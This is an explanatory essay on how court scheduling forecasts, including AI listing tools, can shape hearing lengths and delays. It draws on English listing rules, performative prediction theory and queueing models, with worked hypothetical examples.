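# When Court and Agency Scheduling Forecasts Change the Outcomes They Predict

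## What do courts and agencies forecast when they schedule?

Listing, which courts in the United States call docketing or calendaring, means assigning each case a day, a courtroom and a judge. Schedulers have to forecast how long a hearing will run, whether a defendant will turn up and whether the parties will settle at the last minute. These forecasts used to come from lawyers' estimates and clerks' experience, but some now come from software fitted to the records of past cases. *Hardwiring Justice*, by the retired American judge MacKenzie (2026), describes tools that estimate hearing lengths, predict postponements and absences, and arrange court calendars accordingly.

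A forecast that a hearing will take half an hour can cause it to take half an hour, because the court will probably set aside that much time and the lawyers will prepare for a hearing of that length. How often this happens, and how much harm or good it does, is largely unknown. No published study appears to have measured the whole loop, from forecast to schedule to outcome and back to the next forecast, in a court that schedules with AI.

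### How a case gets its date

Judges in England and Wales have just rewritten the rules for scheduling cases, known as listing, in the Crown Court, which tries the more serious criminal cases. Under the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Practice Direction on Listing in the Criminal Courts* (2026), in force since 1 October, the Resident Judge at each court centre is responsible for listing, and court staff called listing officers do the daily work under that judge's direction. Early in the case, a judge puts it in one of seven priority tiers, mainly according to the harm that delay would do to the people involved. The tier usually determines whether the trial gets a Fixed Date or a Flexible Date. A Fixed Date is a particular day for which the court is highly confident of having a judge and a room, while a Flexible Date can move within a week.

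Under the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Guidance for Listing Officers and HMCTS Staff* (2026), the listing officer then looks for a slot that fits the time estimate, the parties' readiness, any legal limit on how long the defendant may wait in custody, and the need for interpreters, courtroom security, and a judge with authority to try that kind of case. The court settles the list in stages and can revise the forecasts at each one. It publishes an Advance List four weeks before the trial week, and staff meet prosecutors the following week to review which trials look likely to go ahead. A Firm List comes out two weeks before the trial week, and the final Daily List appears the afternoon before the hearing.

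Agencies that decide claims, such as those for disability benefits or asylum, have much the same scheduling problem, with officials or tribunal members in place of judges.

Judge time is the scarce resource. A hearing needs a judge, a room, lawyers and witnesses at the same time, and an hour that a judge loses when a hearing collapses cannot be saved for later. *Modernising staffing and court management*, an OECD study of the Irish courts, calculated how many judges the country needed by multiplying the number of new cases of each type by the average judge time per case, then dividing by the hours a judge works in a year. If a court receives 6,000 cases a year at three hours each and a judge works 1,200 hours a year, the court needs fifteen judges. If planners assume two and a half hours per case instead, the estimate falls to twelve and a half.

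Shortages create a backlog of cases that a court has received but not finished. The Crown Court's backlog was nearly 80,000 cases in September 2025, and the worst-hit courts were setting trial dates in 2030, according to retired judge Sir Brian Leveson's *Independent Review of the Criminal Courts* (2026). The government has since lifted the financial limit on the court's work for the year, but the Ministry of Justice still projects a backlog of 113,000 by 2029. Money alone does not quickly produce more experienced criminal lawyers, as Leveson points out, so the pressure to use each courtroom day fully is unlikely to ease soon.

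### Five forecasts, and what each one sets off

The first forecast is hearing length, which determines how much time the court sets aside. In the Crown Court, the parties estimate it in days, half days or hours, and must include time for the jury to deliberate. A judge reviews the estimate at every hearing before trial. UK Parliament's *Court Modernisation* (2026), a ministerial statement, announced pilots at two Crown Courts of software intended to give listing officers fuller information about how long cases are likely to take.

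Courts also forecast whether a hearing will go ahead. An ineffective trial does not start on its listed day and needs a new date. A cracked trial ends on its listed day without being heard, for example when the defendant pleads guilty that morning. Ineffective trials rose from about 15% of Crown Court trials before the pandemic to 25% in 2024, according to *Productivity in the Crown Court*. Courts usually respond by over-listing, which means scheduling more cases than they can hear because they expect some to drop out. England's Lady Chief Justice wants better forecasts and has said that data and AI could help predict which trials will overrun or finish early, the Law Gazette reported.

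It is uncertain how good such forecasts can be. In *From Arraignment to Resolution*, Rosen and Culotta (2026) fitted a model to 2,533 criminal cases from a mid-sized American city to predict which of twenty events, such as a postponement, plea or verdict, would happen at each case's next proceeding. The model scored 0.57 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both false alarms and missed events, against 0.18 for random guesses weighted by how common each event was. The model's score is somewhat generous because the researchers supplied the number of events to pick at each step. They built the model to help outsiders watch the courts, and nobody uses it for scheduling.

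Forecasts of non-attendance can lead to different actions. A judge who sees a high "failure to appear" score may detain the defendant before trial, and a clerk may double-book the slot. A court could also send a reminder or offer a better time. *End-to-End Optimization and Learning of Fair Court Schedules* (Dinh, Kotary and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system for offering better times. It estimates each defendant's chance of attending each slot from facts such as employment, transport and childcare. In one illustration, a defendant has an 80% chance of attending the first slot of the day, 20% for the second and none for the rest. An algorithm then matches people to slots, with emphasis on raising the lowest chances, so that it does not achieve a good average by giving someone a slot they cannot attend. The researchers tested the system on synthetic data because no suitable court records existed.

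Forecasts of time to resolution, or how long a case will take from start to finish, guide slower decisions: where to put an extra judge, which cases need early attention, and which track (a procedural route, such as fast or standard) a case should follow. *Predicting delays in Indian lower courts using AutoML and Decision Forests* (2023) describes a model that makes such forecasts for courts that hold 87.4% of India's pending cases. The work included a classifier to pick out cases whose delay would exceed the average of about three years.

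The last of the five forecasts is the likely result. A court that expects a case to settle, or a claim to fail, may give it a shorter process. Resident Judges in England can now set up Short Trial Courts for cases with a realistic prospect of ending without a full trial, and may list those cases earlier than their tier would suggest. For tribunals, a report covered by the Law Gazette proposes software that would check whether a case meets eligibility criteria and suggest a hearing pathway, which comes close to forecasting who can win. Waiting for more paperwork before sorting cases may not help much. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026) compared civil cases of similar length and found that forecasts of how they would end were about as uncertain late in a case as at its first filing. Cases that lasted longer were harder to predict from the start.

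### Three ways a forecast can change its outcome

In a hypothetical case, a landlord sues a tenant for unpaid rent, the tenant replies that the flat was too damp to live in, and the court's software forecasts a thirty-minute hearing. The hearing would take an hour if the forecast did not affect its length.

The court uses the forecast to allocate its resources. The listing officer gives the case a thirty-minute slot with another case immediately after it, and because people are waiting outside, the judge cuts the questioning short and rules on time.

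The time a court allots to a hearing can change what the parties do. For example, a tenant's lawyer sees a thirty-minute slot and decides there is no time for the surveyor who inspected the damp to testify. With one fewer witness, the hearing needs only thirty minutes, as the court forecast.

The scheduling forecast also changes which data the court records. The system logs a thirty-minute hearing but has no field for the hour that the dispute would have taken. When engineers next refit the software, this case counts as evidence that disputes about damp are short.

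The three channels can operate together, as they do here, but they call for different evidence. A researcher studying the first needs to know what judges do when the slot is tight, while studying the second requires looking at lawyers' and parties' choices, many of which they make weeks before anyone enters a courtroom. Leveson believes that distant trial dates reduce the incentive to plead guilty early, and that some defendants hope delay will make witnesses give up. This is an experienced judge's view of the party channel, not a measurement. MacKenzie adds that judges also draw inferences from the schedule. They interpret a five-minute hearing differently from a thirty-minute one, and a docket (the set of cases waiting before a court, judge or agency) that software has sorted by risk can shape their expectations before anyone speaks.

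The recording channel is the least visible. English courts must now be able to identify each trial's estimate, its outcome and, if it was ineffective, the reason, which is more than many courts record. But no court can record how long a hearing would have lasted in a longer slot. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of research on predictions that alter what they predict, describes a parallel in banking, where a lender that uses forecasts to approve loans has repayment records only for the people it approved.

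Staffing plans can also make their own assumptions come true, though more slowly. If the planners in the earlier example assume two and a half hours per case and the court gets twelve and a half judges, those judges will have two and a half hours for each case. A study of their working time would then find the assumption correct.

### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts

Using a self-fulfilling forecast makes the predicted outcome more likely, as with the thirty-minute hearing, while using a self-defeating forecast makes it less likely. Fybish and Susnjak give hospital examples of both. A prediction that a patient will die may lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. A prediction that a patient will soon be back in hospital may lead to follow-up care that keeps the patient at home. Performative prediction, the branch of machine learning theory that studies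 predictions that change the data used to judge them, defines both ideas formally.

Whether a forecast makes the predicted outcome more or less likely depends on how people act on it. Suppose software gives a defendant a 40% chance of missing court. If the court sends a text message and offers a later slot that fits the defendant's shifts, the chance falls. If the court double-books the slot instead, people who do come wait all morning and go home unheard. Some of them may not come back, in which case the forecast has helped cause the absences it predicted.

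A forecast meant to prevent something should therefore be self-defeating. In *Automated Reminders Reduce Incarceration for Missed Court Dates*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 5,709 clients of a Californian public defender's office to get either text reminders before their court dates or none. Judges issued arrest warrants for missing the first date to 12.1% of those without reminders and 9.7% of those with them. The trial did not use forecasts to choose who got reminders, so it measures only how reminders affect attendance. But suppose a forecaster had put the whole group's risk at 12.1%. That forecast would have been right for the clients without reminders and 2.4 points too high for those with them, and the gap would look like forecasting error even though the reminders caused it.

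Feedback from a forecast to its outcome is not necessarily a fault, even when it makes the forecast come true. The English practice direction obliges the parties to manage a trial so that it finishes within the estimate, and non-trial hearings must finish within their allotted time unless circumstances are exceptional. These rules deliberately turn the forecast into a target. The target saves time that other cases need, provided the estimate leaves room for everything that matters. If the estimate is too short, as with the tenant's surveyor, the hearing still ends on schedule but somebody loses evidence.

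### Rules, listing officers and learned models

A fixed rule can act on a forecast without any AI. In the Crown Court, a case estimated to last more than five days goes into at least the second-highest tier for ordinary cases, and that tier normally brings a Fixed Date. A lawyer who wants a firm date therefore has a reason to estimate six days rather than five, and once the court has set aside six days, the parties have less pressure to finish in five. The rule is two months old, and there is no evidence yet that anyone has raised an estimate to get a firm date.

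A listing officer's judgement can also affect the outcomes it predicts. An officer who has seen many assault trials collapse on the day may list two for one courtroom. If both are ready, one cannot be heard that day, and the officer has seen another assault trial fail to go ahead. The English guidance guards against some of this. Officers may not alter an estimate that a judge has confirmed merely to fit the diary, and they should not treat a possible guilty plea as certain without reliable information.

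A learned model differs from both because a fitting procedure extracts the link between damp and thirty minutes from old cases, without anyone writing it down. The model's output may look just like an officer's estimate, and it can act through the same three channels.

One thing software adds is scale. According to *ECCM Project Overview*, American state trial courts resolved more than 5 million felony and 13 million misdemeanor cases in 2016. A widely used tool could shift a few minutes in a very large number of hearings without making any single one look odd. England already has a national platform, ListAssist, for its civil and family courts and tribunals. According to *Scheduling and listing*, by the English courts service HMCTS, ListAssist automatically lists routine hearings, for which staff had often used paper diaries and disconnected spreadsheets.

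Software also makes listing more uniform. Leveson found no consistent approach to listing across England and Wales, and recommended a national framework that could readily become a digital tool. The judges have published the framework and, according to the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Judicial Response to the Independent Review of the Criminal Courts* (2026), are exploring with the courts service how AI might assist listing decisions, on the principle that it must not replace human ones. Consistency benefits the people waiting, but it makes forecasting errors harder to detect. When fifty officers guess differently, some of their errors cancel, and a court that allows an hour for damp disputes can be compared with a neighbouring court that allows thirty minutes. A single model makes the same error everywhere, so no such comparison is possible.

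A model can also be retrained, or refitted on data gathered after it came into use. A fixed rule changes only when somebody rewrites it. A listing officer also learns from results, but may remember that the judge hurried the tenant's case, or hear about it from an annoyed lawyer. HMCTS credits ListAssist with insights into hearing durations, where older methods had left no reliable data on how courts used judicial time. Such durations are the obvious data for refitting a model of hearing length, but they don't include the reason a hearing ended when it did.

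## When does a forecast make itself true?

Economists worried about forecasts that change their own outcomes long before anyone trained a model on court records. The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the problem to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that nobody could forecast an economy with economic theory and statistics alone. He reasoned that people would act on a forecast that carried enough authority, and that their actions would change the outcome.

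Adjusting a forecast for people's reaction to it does not obviously make it accurate. Suppose a court announces that its cases will take 200 days, and people respond in a way that makes them take 220. If the court announces 220 instead, people respond to the new figure and the cases take 232, so each correction seems to require another.

In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately the social scientist Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast can come true even when people react to it. Let F be the forecast, and let R(F) be the outcome after people have acted on it. The forecast comes true if R(F) = F. At least one such forecast exists if R is continuous, meaning it has no sudden jumps, and if forecasts and outcomes stay within the same fixed limits.

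Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain the proof with a pencil and a square. The forecast runs along the bottom of the square, from 0 to 1,000 days, and the outcome runs up the side on the same scale. The two are equal at every point on the diagonal. The response curve starts on the left edge, on or above the diagonal, because no delay is shorter than zero. It ends on the right edge, on or below the diagonal, because no delay exceeds 1,000 days. Anyone who draws the curve without lifting the pencil must therefore touch the diagonal.

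The theorem does not show how to find the forecast. The philosopher Roger Buck took it to mean that a forecaster could catch up with the public through a series of corrections, but Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, replied that he had misunderstood it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, adds that the forecaster has to know R, including how far people believe the forecast. A court whose dates lawyers distrust would therefore need a different forecast from one whose dates they trust. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, showed that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses a very narrow class of data. Jordan was modelling markets, but court software also draws on many facts at once.

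### What happens when a court keeps retraining

A court that uses a learned model will probably issue forecasts, wait for the results and refit the model to them, rather than try to solve R(F) = F.

In a hypothetical court, the actual delay is 100 days plus 0.6 times the forecast delay. The 100 days are for work that the case needs anyway, and the rest arises because people who expect a long wait start preparing later. If the first forecast is 100 days, cases take 160. Engineers retrain the model, it forecasts 160, and cases take 196. After another retraining, it forecasts 196, and cases take 217.6. With more rounds, the forecast and the actual delay both approach 250 days, because 100 plus 0.6 times 250 is 250. At this stable point the forecast is exactly right, and retraining leaves it unchanged.

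Each retraining moves the forecast 40% of the remaining way to 250 days, so after ten rounds it is within a day of that figure. The first forecast is 60 days shorter than the typical case actually takes, the second 36 and the third 21.6. The engineers see their errors shrink while the typical case goes from taking 160 days to taking 250.

Whether a forecast makes itself true depends on the slope, which is how many days the actual delay changes when the forecast rises by one day.

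| Actual delay, in days | First forecast | Next four forecasts | Where retraining leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 + 0.6 × forecast | 100 | 160, 196, 217.6, 230.6 | Settles at 250 |
| 100 + 1.1 × forecast | 100 | 210, 331, 464.1, 610.5 | Grows without limit |
| 100 − 0.5 × forecast | 100 | 50, 75, 62.5, 68.8 | Settles at 66.7 |

With a slope of 1.1, every extra day in the forecast adds 1.1 days to the delay. The only solution to R(F) = F is minus 1,000 days, which is impossible for a delay. In a real court, something would eventually stop the growth. Claimants might give up, or the government might send more judges, and the response would then no longer be a straight line.

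The slope of −0.5 describes a self-defeating forecast. A long forecast prompts the court to find more judge time, which shortens the delay. The next forecast is then shorter, so the court makes less effort and the delay grows again. The forecasts swing above and below 66.7 days and gradually settle there, so even a self-defeating forecast can end up accurate. With a slope of −1, the forecasts would alternate between 100 and zero days forever.

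Palacio-Vera offers one explanation of why some slopes are positive and others negative. "Trackers", like depositors in a bank run, do what they expect most other people to do, which makes forecasts self-fulfilling. "Hermits" do the opposite, like drivers who avoid a road they expect to be busy. A lawyer who prepares late because the other side will probably be late too is a tracker, while one who asks for an unpopular hearing day to avoid the queue is a hermit. A court presumably has both, and its overall slope would depend on the mix.

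### The conditions for retraining to settle

A real model produces different forecasts for different cases, so a single response curve is not enough. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues supplied the general framework in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They write θ (theta) for the model's settings, the numbers that engineers choose by fitting it to data. D(θ) is the distribution of cases and outcomes that appears once people act on that model. They call D the distribution map, and it takes the place of the R used for a single forecast.

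The framework also needs a loss, written ℓ(z; θ), which is the penalty for the model's error on a case z. A common choice is the square of the difference between forecast and outcome. The *performative risk* is the average loss on the cases that the model's own use produces:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ).

A model is at a *stable point* if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that the first model's use helped produce. A model is at an *optimal point* if it has the lowest performative risk, which is the loss a model would have on the data its own use would produce. A stable model may not be optimal, because another model could have a lower loss once its own use had changed the data.

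Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε (epsilon) is the sensitivity of the data to the model. If the model's settings change by one unit, the distribution of cases moves by at most ε, measured by the "earth mover's distance". This is the smallest average distance the cases would have to shift to turn one distribution into the other. γ (gamma) is the minimum curvature of the loss, or how sharply the penalty steepens as the settings move away from their best values. β (beta) limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the data or the settings change.

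In the delay example, the model's only setting is the forecast itself. Changing the forecast by one day moves every outcome by 0.6 days, so ε is 0.6. For squared error, γ and β are both 2, so γ/β is 1. The condition holds because ε is less than γ/β, and each retraining multiplies the distance from the stable point by εβ/γ, or 0.6. If a one-day change in the forecast moved outcomes by 1.1 days instead, the condition would fail.

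The three requirements are a curved loss, a gradual change in the loss's slope, and a low enough sensitivity. Perdomo and colleagues showed that if any one of them is missing, retraining can fail to settle, though it won't necessarily.

### Two courts with the same rules and different delays

The response may also be S-shaped. Suppose people in another hypothetical court take little notice of forecasts below 160 days, react strongly to those between 160 and 240, and already assume the worst above 240. The actual delay is 96 + 0.2F days for forecasts up to 160 days, 200 + 1.8(F − 200) for those between 160 and 240, and 224 + 0.2F for those above 240.

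If this court's first forecast is 190 days, the next ones are 182, 167.6, 141.7 and 124.3, and they settle at 120. If its first forecast is 210 days, the next ones are 218, 232.4, 258.3 and 275.7, and they settle at 280. The 20-day difference between the first forecasts becomes a permanent difference of 160 days, although the judges, cases and rules are the same. A forecast of exactly 200 would also come true, but even the slightest error would move later forecasts away from it, so in practice the court ends at 120 or 280.

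In *Approximate Regions of Attraction in Learning with Decision-Dependent Distributions* (2021), Dong and Ratliff worked out which starting models lead to which end point when there are several. They expect the starting model to matter a lot in many real settings. A court that fitted its first model to records from the pandemic might settle into slow case processing, while an identical court that fitted its first model to later records might settle into faster processing. Both courts would eventually have accurate models, and neither court's data would show that another outcome was possible.

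### Minimising error and minimising delay

In the first example, a forecast of 250 days has no error, while a forecast of 100 days is 60 days too low. But cases finish 90 days sooner with the 100-day forecast. Engineers who minimise error will choose 250 days, whereas if they minimised delay they would choose the lowest forecast they could.

A court should not publish a forecast it knows to be false, and could not do so for long, because lawyers would notice that cases announced at 100 days took 160 and would stop acting on the announcements. It would do better to change how lawyers respond to the forecast. If the court enforced preparation deadlines regardless of the trial date, and this halved the slope from 0.6 to 0.3, the stable point would fall from 250 days to about 143, and a forecast at that point would still be accurate.

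Engineers who care only about reducing forecast error can still have a reason to influence outcomes. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin, and the same algebra applies to a court. Suppose that half of trials have a confirmed key witness and half do not. Without a forecast, 60% of trials with a confirmed witness go ahead, as do 40% of the others. For each percentage point a forecast is above or below 50%, the true chance that the trial goes ahead rises or falls by a quarter of a point, perhaps because staff put their effort into trials that look likely to proceed.

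The stable forecasts, 63.3% and 36.7%, match the actual rates. The forecasts with the lowest performative risk are 70% and 30%, which produce actual rates of 65% and 35%. These forecasts are exaggerated by five points, but their average squared error is 0.2300, compared with 0.2322 for the stable forecasts, because the exaggeration makes outcomes easier to predict. The disadvantage is that trials without a confirmed witness go ahead less often than they would under the stable forecasts.

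Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish *learning*, which fits the current data better, from *steering*, which moves the data towards something easier to predict. Ordinary retraining does not deliberately steer, because it compares models only on existing data. If the loss has enough curvature (γ) and outcomes respond weakly to the model (small ε), the stable and optimal points are close together anyway. Perdomo and colleagues bound the distance between them by 2Lε/γ, where L is the maximum rate at which the loss changes with the data.

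Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that confirming a model is stable is much easier than confirming it is optimal. Engineers can check stability using only data from the model in use, but to check optimality they need to know what would have happened under every other model.

Researchers disagree about whether to use a forecast's influence or try to cancel it. According to Fybish and Susnjak, Khosrowi objects to both approaches because using the influence may let values shape a model in ways that damage its credibility, while cancelling it may give up real benefits. The credibility problem looks serious for courts. If officials skewed a forecast to speed up the list, they would find it hard to defend that forecast to a party who got a shorter hearing because of it.

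### Calibrated forecasts that explain nothing

Forecasts are calibrated when their probabilities match observed frequencies, so if software gives a group of trials a 70% chance of going ahead, about 70% of them should. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proved that one can always find calibrated forecasts efficiently, however outcomes respond to them. This holds even when the response has jumps, which the 1954 theorem and most later convergence results exclude.

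The method makes forecasts one at a time and keeps a tally of past errors, giving more weight to errors on similar cases. It chooses each new forecast to offset that tally. After training, it keeps every version of the forecasting rule it has used and picks one at random for each new case. The remaining miscalibration is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of training cases, so halving it takes about four times as many cases.

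Choosing the forecast at random deals with jumps in the true chance of an event. Perdomo gives an example in which the true chance is always one point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it if the forecast is higher. No single forecast can match the true chance. Suppose a court's software chooses at random between 50% and a figure very slightly above it. Half the time the true chance is 51%, and half the time it is about 49%, so the forecasts are right on average.

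The forecasts are also useless for scheduling. Every trial gets practically the same forecast, so they explain none of the variation in what happens. They pass the calibration test even though half the trials do not go ahead. Their average squared error is about 0.25, the worst that any forecast could produce in this example. If the software had forecast 100% for every trial, 99% would have gone ahead and the error would have been about 0.01.

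Perdomo built the example to make a mathematical point, and no court is known to respond like this. Calibration is still useful, since a court that plans around a 70% chance needs events forecast at 70% to happen about 70% of the time. The example shows only that a calibrated forecast can be consistent with a very bad outcome, which is one reason accuracy checks after deployment can mislead.

Applying the result to courts is also difficult because the mathematics assumes that a case's outcome depends only on that case's own facts and forecast. Cases in a court share judges, so a forecast that gives one trial an extra day may lead the court to postpone another.

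### When old forecasts leave a backlog

In the 2020 framework, the data depend only on the model currently in use, not on earlier models. This does not hold for a court with a backlog, because cases that went unheard under last year's forecasts are still waiting this year.

*Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) extends the earlier framework by letting new data depend on the previous data, called the state, as well as on the current model. A model and a state form a stable pair if the state stays the same while the model is in use and no other model fits that state better.

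Memory makes it harder for retraining to settle. The condition becomes ε(1 + β/γ) < 1, where ε now limits the influence of both the previous state and the model. With squared error, ε must be below 1/2 instead of 1.

The delay example shows why. Suppose the actual delay is 100 days, plus 0.6 times the forecast, plus 0.3 times the delay in the previous round. With retraining, the delay still settles, but at 1,000 days instead of the 250 it reaches when the previous delay has no effect. If the previous delay is also multiplied by 0.6, the delays never settle, even though the response to the forecast is unchanged. Starting from a forecast and a previous delay of 100 days each, they run 220, 364, 536.8 and upwards.

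Engineers could wait until one model has had its full effect before retraining. Brown and colleagues tested this in a simulation of loan applicants, who changed their financial details in response to a lender's model. Three groups of applicants learned of each new model at different speeds. Waiting needed fewer retrainings when applicants responded weakly or moderately, but took longer overall.

In the simulation, all three groups began with identical finances, but the fastest group received about 2% more favourable predictions than the slowest over the first ten rounds, whether or not the lender waited. This advantage later disappeared. In a housing court, a landlord's law firm with hundreds of cases would probably notice a scheduling change long before a tenant with one case, though this is only an analogy because the simulation contains no courts.

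A backlog may also violate a more basic assumption, that the influence of the past fades if the model stays the same. Brown and colleagues concentrate on systems where this holds. If a court keeps receiving more cases than it finishes, its backlog grows under any fixed forecast and never reaches a settled state for the model to match. The projected rise in the Crown Court's backlog suggests this is a realistic possibility.

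*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the theory to data that can depend in any way on the full history of deployed models. Under its definition, a sequence of models is stable if no single fixed model would have had a lower loss on the data that the sequence produced. This is a weaker standard than settling on one forecast, and meeting it would not prevent long delays.

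### How well the assumptions fit a court

The evidence for all of this comes from mathematical proofs and simulations. They cover how a deployed forecast affects new data and how that data affects the next forecast, under stated assumptions, but they don't measure how a court responds.

The response to a forecast jumps, rather than changing smoothly, when a rule takes effect at a threshold. Courts have many such rules, including the Crown Court's five-day line for a firmer date. Perdomo gives an example from schools, where counsellors give extra help to students whose predicted chances fall below a fixed line.

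Retraining can cycle forever when a small change in the forecast causes a jump in the outcome. Suppose that a court brings in an extra judge whenever the forecast delay exceeds 180 days. Cases take 120 days with the extra judge and 240 without. A forecast of 240 brings in the judge, so cases take 120 days. The retrained model then forecasts 120, so the court withdraws the judge and cases take 240 days again. Perdomo and colleagues give an abstract version of this example, in which the forecasts alternate between 1 and 0 and no stable point exists. People may apply some thresholds flexibly, but software that applies a rule automatically will switch exactly at the threshold.

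The condition ε < γ/β is useful only to someone who knows the sensitivity, ε. Engineers choose the loss, so they can calculate γ and β. But Brown and colleagues concede that there is "no clear way to verify in practice" that a fixed response exists, let alone to measure how sensitive it is. They present their guarantees as conditional on the world not reacting too strongly.

Kehrenberg and colleagues sort problems by how much is known about the distribution map. Engineers who know the map well enough to simulate it can retrain a model repeatedly in the simulation before it affects anyone. A court normally has only the records produced under the forecasts it has used, so it would have to estimate the map, ideally by experiment.

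According to *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026), standard convergence results still need the sensitivity to be small relative to the curvature of the loss. Sensitivity is also a problem when a court forecasts a range, such as 150 to 300 days, instead of a single figure. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) studies ranges meant to contain the true outcome in a guaranteed share of cases. It measures sensitivity by how much a change in the forecasting rule can alter the probability of any event, and proves that the guarantee becomes impossible once that sensitivity reaches 1.

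The theory also assumes that engineers can repeatedly deploy a model, collect the data it produces and retrain it while everything else stays the same. If cases take around 250 days, ten rounds would take nearly seven years. The quickest cases in each round finish first, so engineers who retrain early will see too many short delays. Parliament may also change the law, or the judges may rewrite the listing rules as they did in October. Either change could shift the stable point that the court has spent years approaching.

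The original analysis does not cover strong feedback, where εβ/γ is far above 1. Later methods can reach a randomised form of stability even then, but the number of models they deploy grows quickly as the required precision increases. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) addresses how to reach stability with as few deployments as possible. Fewer deployments would suit a court that can learn from only one or two models a year.

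## How does a court queue multiply a small change in expectations?

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, explains why actual delay can rise sharply with forecast delay in a busy court. A forecast may add only a few minutes of work to each case, but those minutes also delay every case behind it.

In the simplest model, cases arrive at random at an average rate λ (lambda), and a single judge can finish them at an average rate μ (mu). The average time between a case's arrival and its completion is

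mean time in system = 1/(μ − λ).

Suppose nine cases arrive each week and the judge can finish ten. The average case then takes one week. Now suppose each case needs 5% more work, perhaps because parties who expect a long wait gather more evidence. The judge can then finish only 9.52 cases a week, and the average case takes about 1.9 weeks.

A queue forms even though the judge has enough time overall, because six cases may arrive one week and twelve the next. The judge cannot use the quiet week to hear cases that nobody has filed yet. Only spare capacity clears the queue after a busy spell, and the extra work cuts that capacity from one case a week to about half a case. The same extra work would have little effect on the queue in a court with more spare capacity.

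| Extra work per case | Mean time with 9 arrivals a week | Mean time with 5 arrivals a week |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 weeks | 0.20 weeks |
| 5% | 1.9 weeks | 0.22 weeks |
| 10% | 11 weeks | 0.24 weeks |
| 12% | Grows without limit | 0.25 weeks |

For small changes, each extra minute of work per case adds 1/(1 − ρ)² minutes to the average time a case spends in the system, where ρ (rho) is the share of time the judge is busy. This multiplier is 4 when the judge is busy 50% of the time and 100 when the judge is busy 90% of the time.

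This multiplier also determines how strongly a forecast can feed back on itself. If the judge works a 40-hour week, each case in the example takes four hours. Suppose the parties add a little work to each case for every extra week of forecast delay. In the court that is 90% busy, the slope exceeds 1 if they add more than 24 minutes per case, and retraining then moves the forecast away from the one-week stable point. In the court that is 50% busy, the slope exceeds 1 only if they add more than ten hours per case.

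Most of the formula's assumptions don't hold in real courts. It assumes that one judge hears cases in order of arrival and finishes each in a single hearing, and that no case settles first. It also assumes that arrivals are independent of each other and of the delay. Booking hearings by appointment spreads the work more evenly and shortens the queue, while repeat hearings lengthen it. Under more realistic assumptions, delay still generally rises steeply near capacity, but the exact figures change.

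The formula also gives the average only after the queue has settled, which takes longer in a busier court. A standard measure of the settling time is 1/(√μ − √λ)², which is about 38 weeks in the original example and 135 weeks after the 5% increase in work. Engineers who retrained their model after six months would fit it to a delay that was still rising.

If ten cases arrive each week and the judge finishes only 9.5, the backlog keeps growing by half a case a week. If each case takes 5% more work, the backlog grows by nearly one case a week.

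### Cases that return to the same judges

Most cases need more than one hearing. *Strategic Customer Behavior in an M/M/1 Feedback Queue with General Payoffs* (Taylor and Wang, 2025) studies a queue in which service sometimes fails and the customer goes to the back. Suppose a judge holds 20 hearings a week and half of them finish a case. With nine arrivals a week, the average time is again one week. If the share that finish a case falls to 47.5%, the average doubles to two weeks. An ineffective trial has a similar effect when the court cannot reuse the slot.

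On Mondays and Fridays, pairs of judges at the Supreme Court of India decide which new cases to admit for a full hearing. According to the Supreme Court Observer, each pair may hear 50 to 67 cases a day, usually for a few minutes each. Admitted cases return for full hearings midweek.

*Service Operations for Justice-on-Time* (Bakshi, Kim and Randhawa, 2025) simulates this court with a model calibrated to data, because the queue is too complicated to solve with a formula. In the model, a case returns to the same judges at each hearing, and those judges divide their time between the two stages. Holiday sittings expand to absorb work left over from the regular year.

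Bakshi and colleagues found that the later stage was overloaded, and that holiday work hid the overload by keeping the performance figures steady. They blame the need to schedule hearings in advance and scheduling guidelines that do not match the judges' capacity. A judge who finishes an admission day early presumably cannot use the time for a full hearing that nobody has prepared for.

A court can therefore have enough time overall but too little for one stage. Suppose a court has 40 hours a week, and admission hearings need 12 of them and later hearings need 24. If it reserves 16 hours for admissions and 24 for later hearings, the later stage has no spare time and its queue grows without limit. Moving two hours from admissions to the later stage gives both stages some spare time.

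In the simulation, a better split of judges' time cut the expected delay by as much as 65%. INFORMS's *Court Backlogs Are Clogging the System* (2025), a press release from the journal's publisher, reports a drop from 275 days to 96. No judge changed a timetable to produce this result, and the simulation cannot establish whether lawyers would be ready for earlier hearings. INFORMS nevertheless says courts can implement the strategy immediately and extends it to appeals courts worldwide, which is more than a simulation of one court can support.

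A count of pending cases does not measure how much work they need. If 65 cases each need another five minutes of judge time and 35 each need two hours, the smaller group needs 70 hours in total and the larger one less than six. Supreme Court Observer's *More than 65 percent pending Supreme Court cases stuck at admission stage* therefore does not necessarily conflict with the finding, even though its figures from the court suggest a bottleneck at the start.

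The Supreme Court of India (2025) also reported a clearance rate of 104.05%, meaning it finished more cases than it received. The queue for full hearings can still grow at that rate, because about 90% of filed cases end after admission hearings. For every 100 new cases, the court might dispose of 98 at the admission stage and six at full hearings, while admitting ten more. Its clearance rate would be 104%, but the queue for full hearings would grow by four.

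Forecasting software fitted to past hours could preserve a bad split of hours between stages, because the later stage would appear to need only the hours it had received, no matter how long its queue was.

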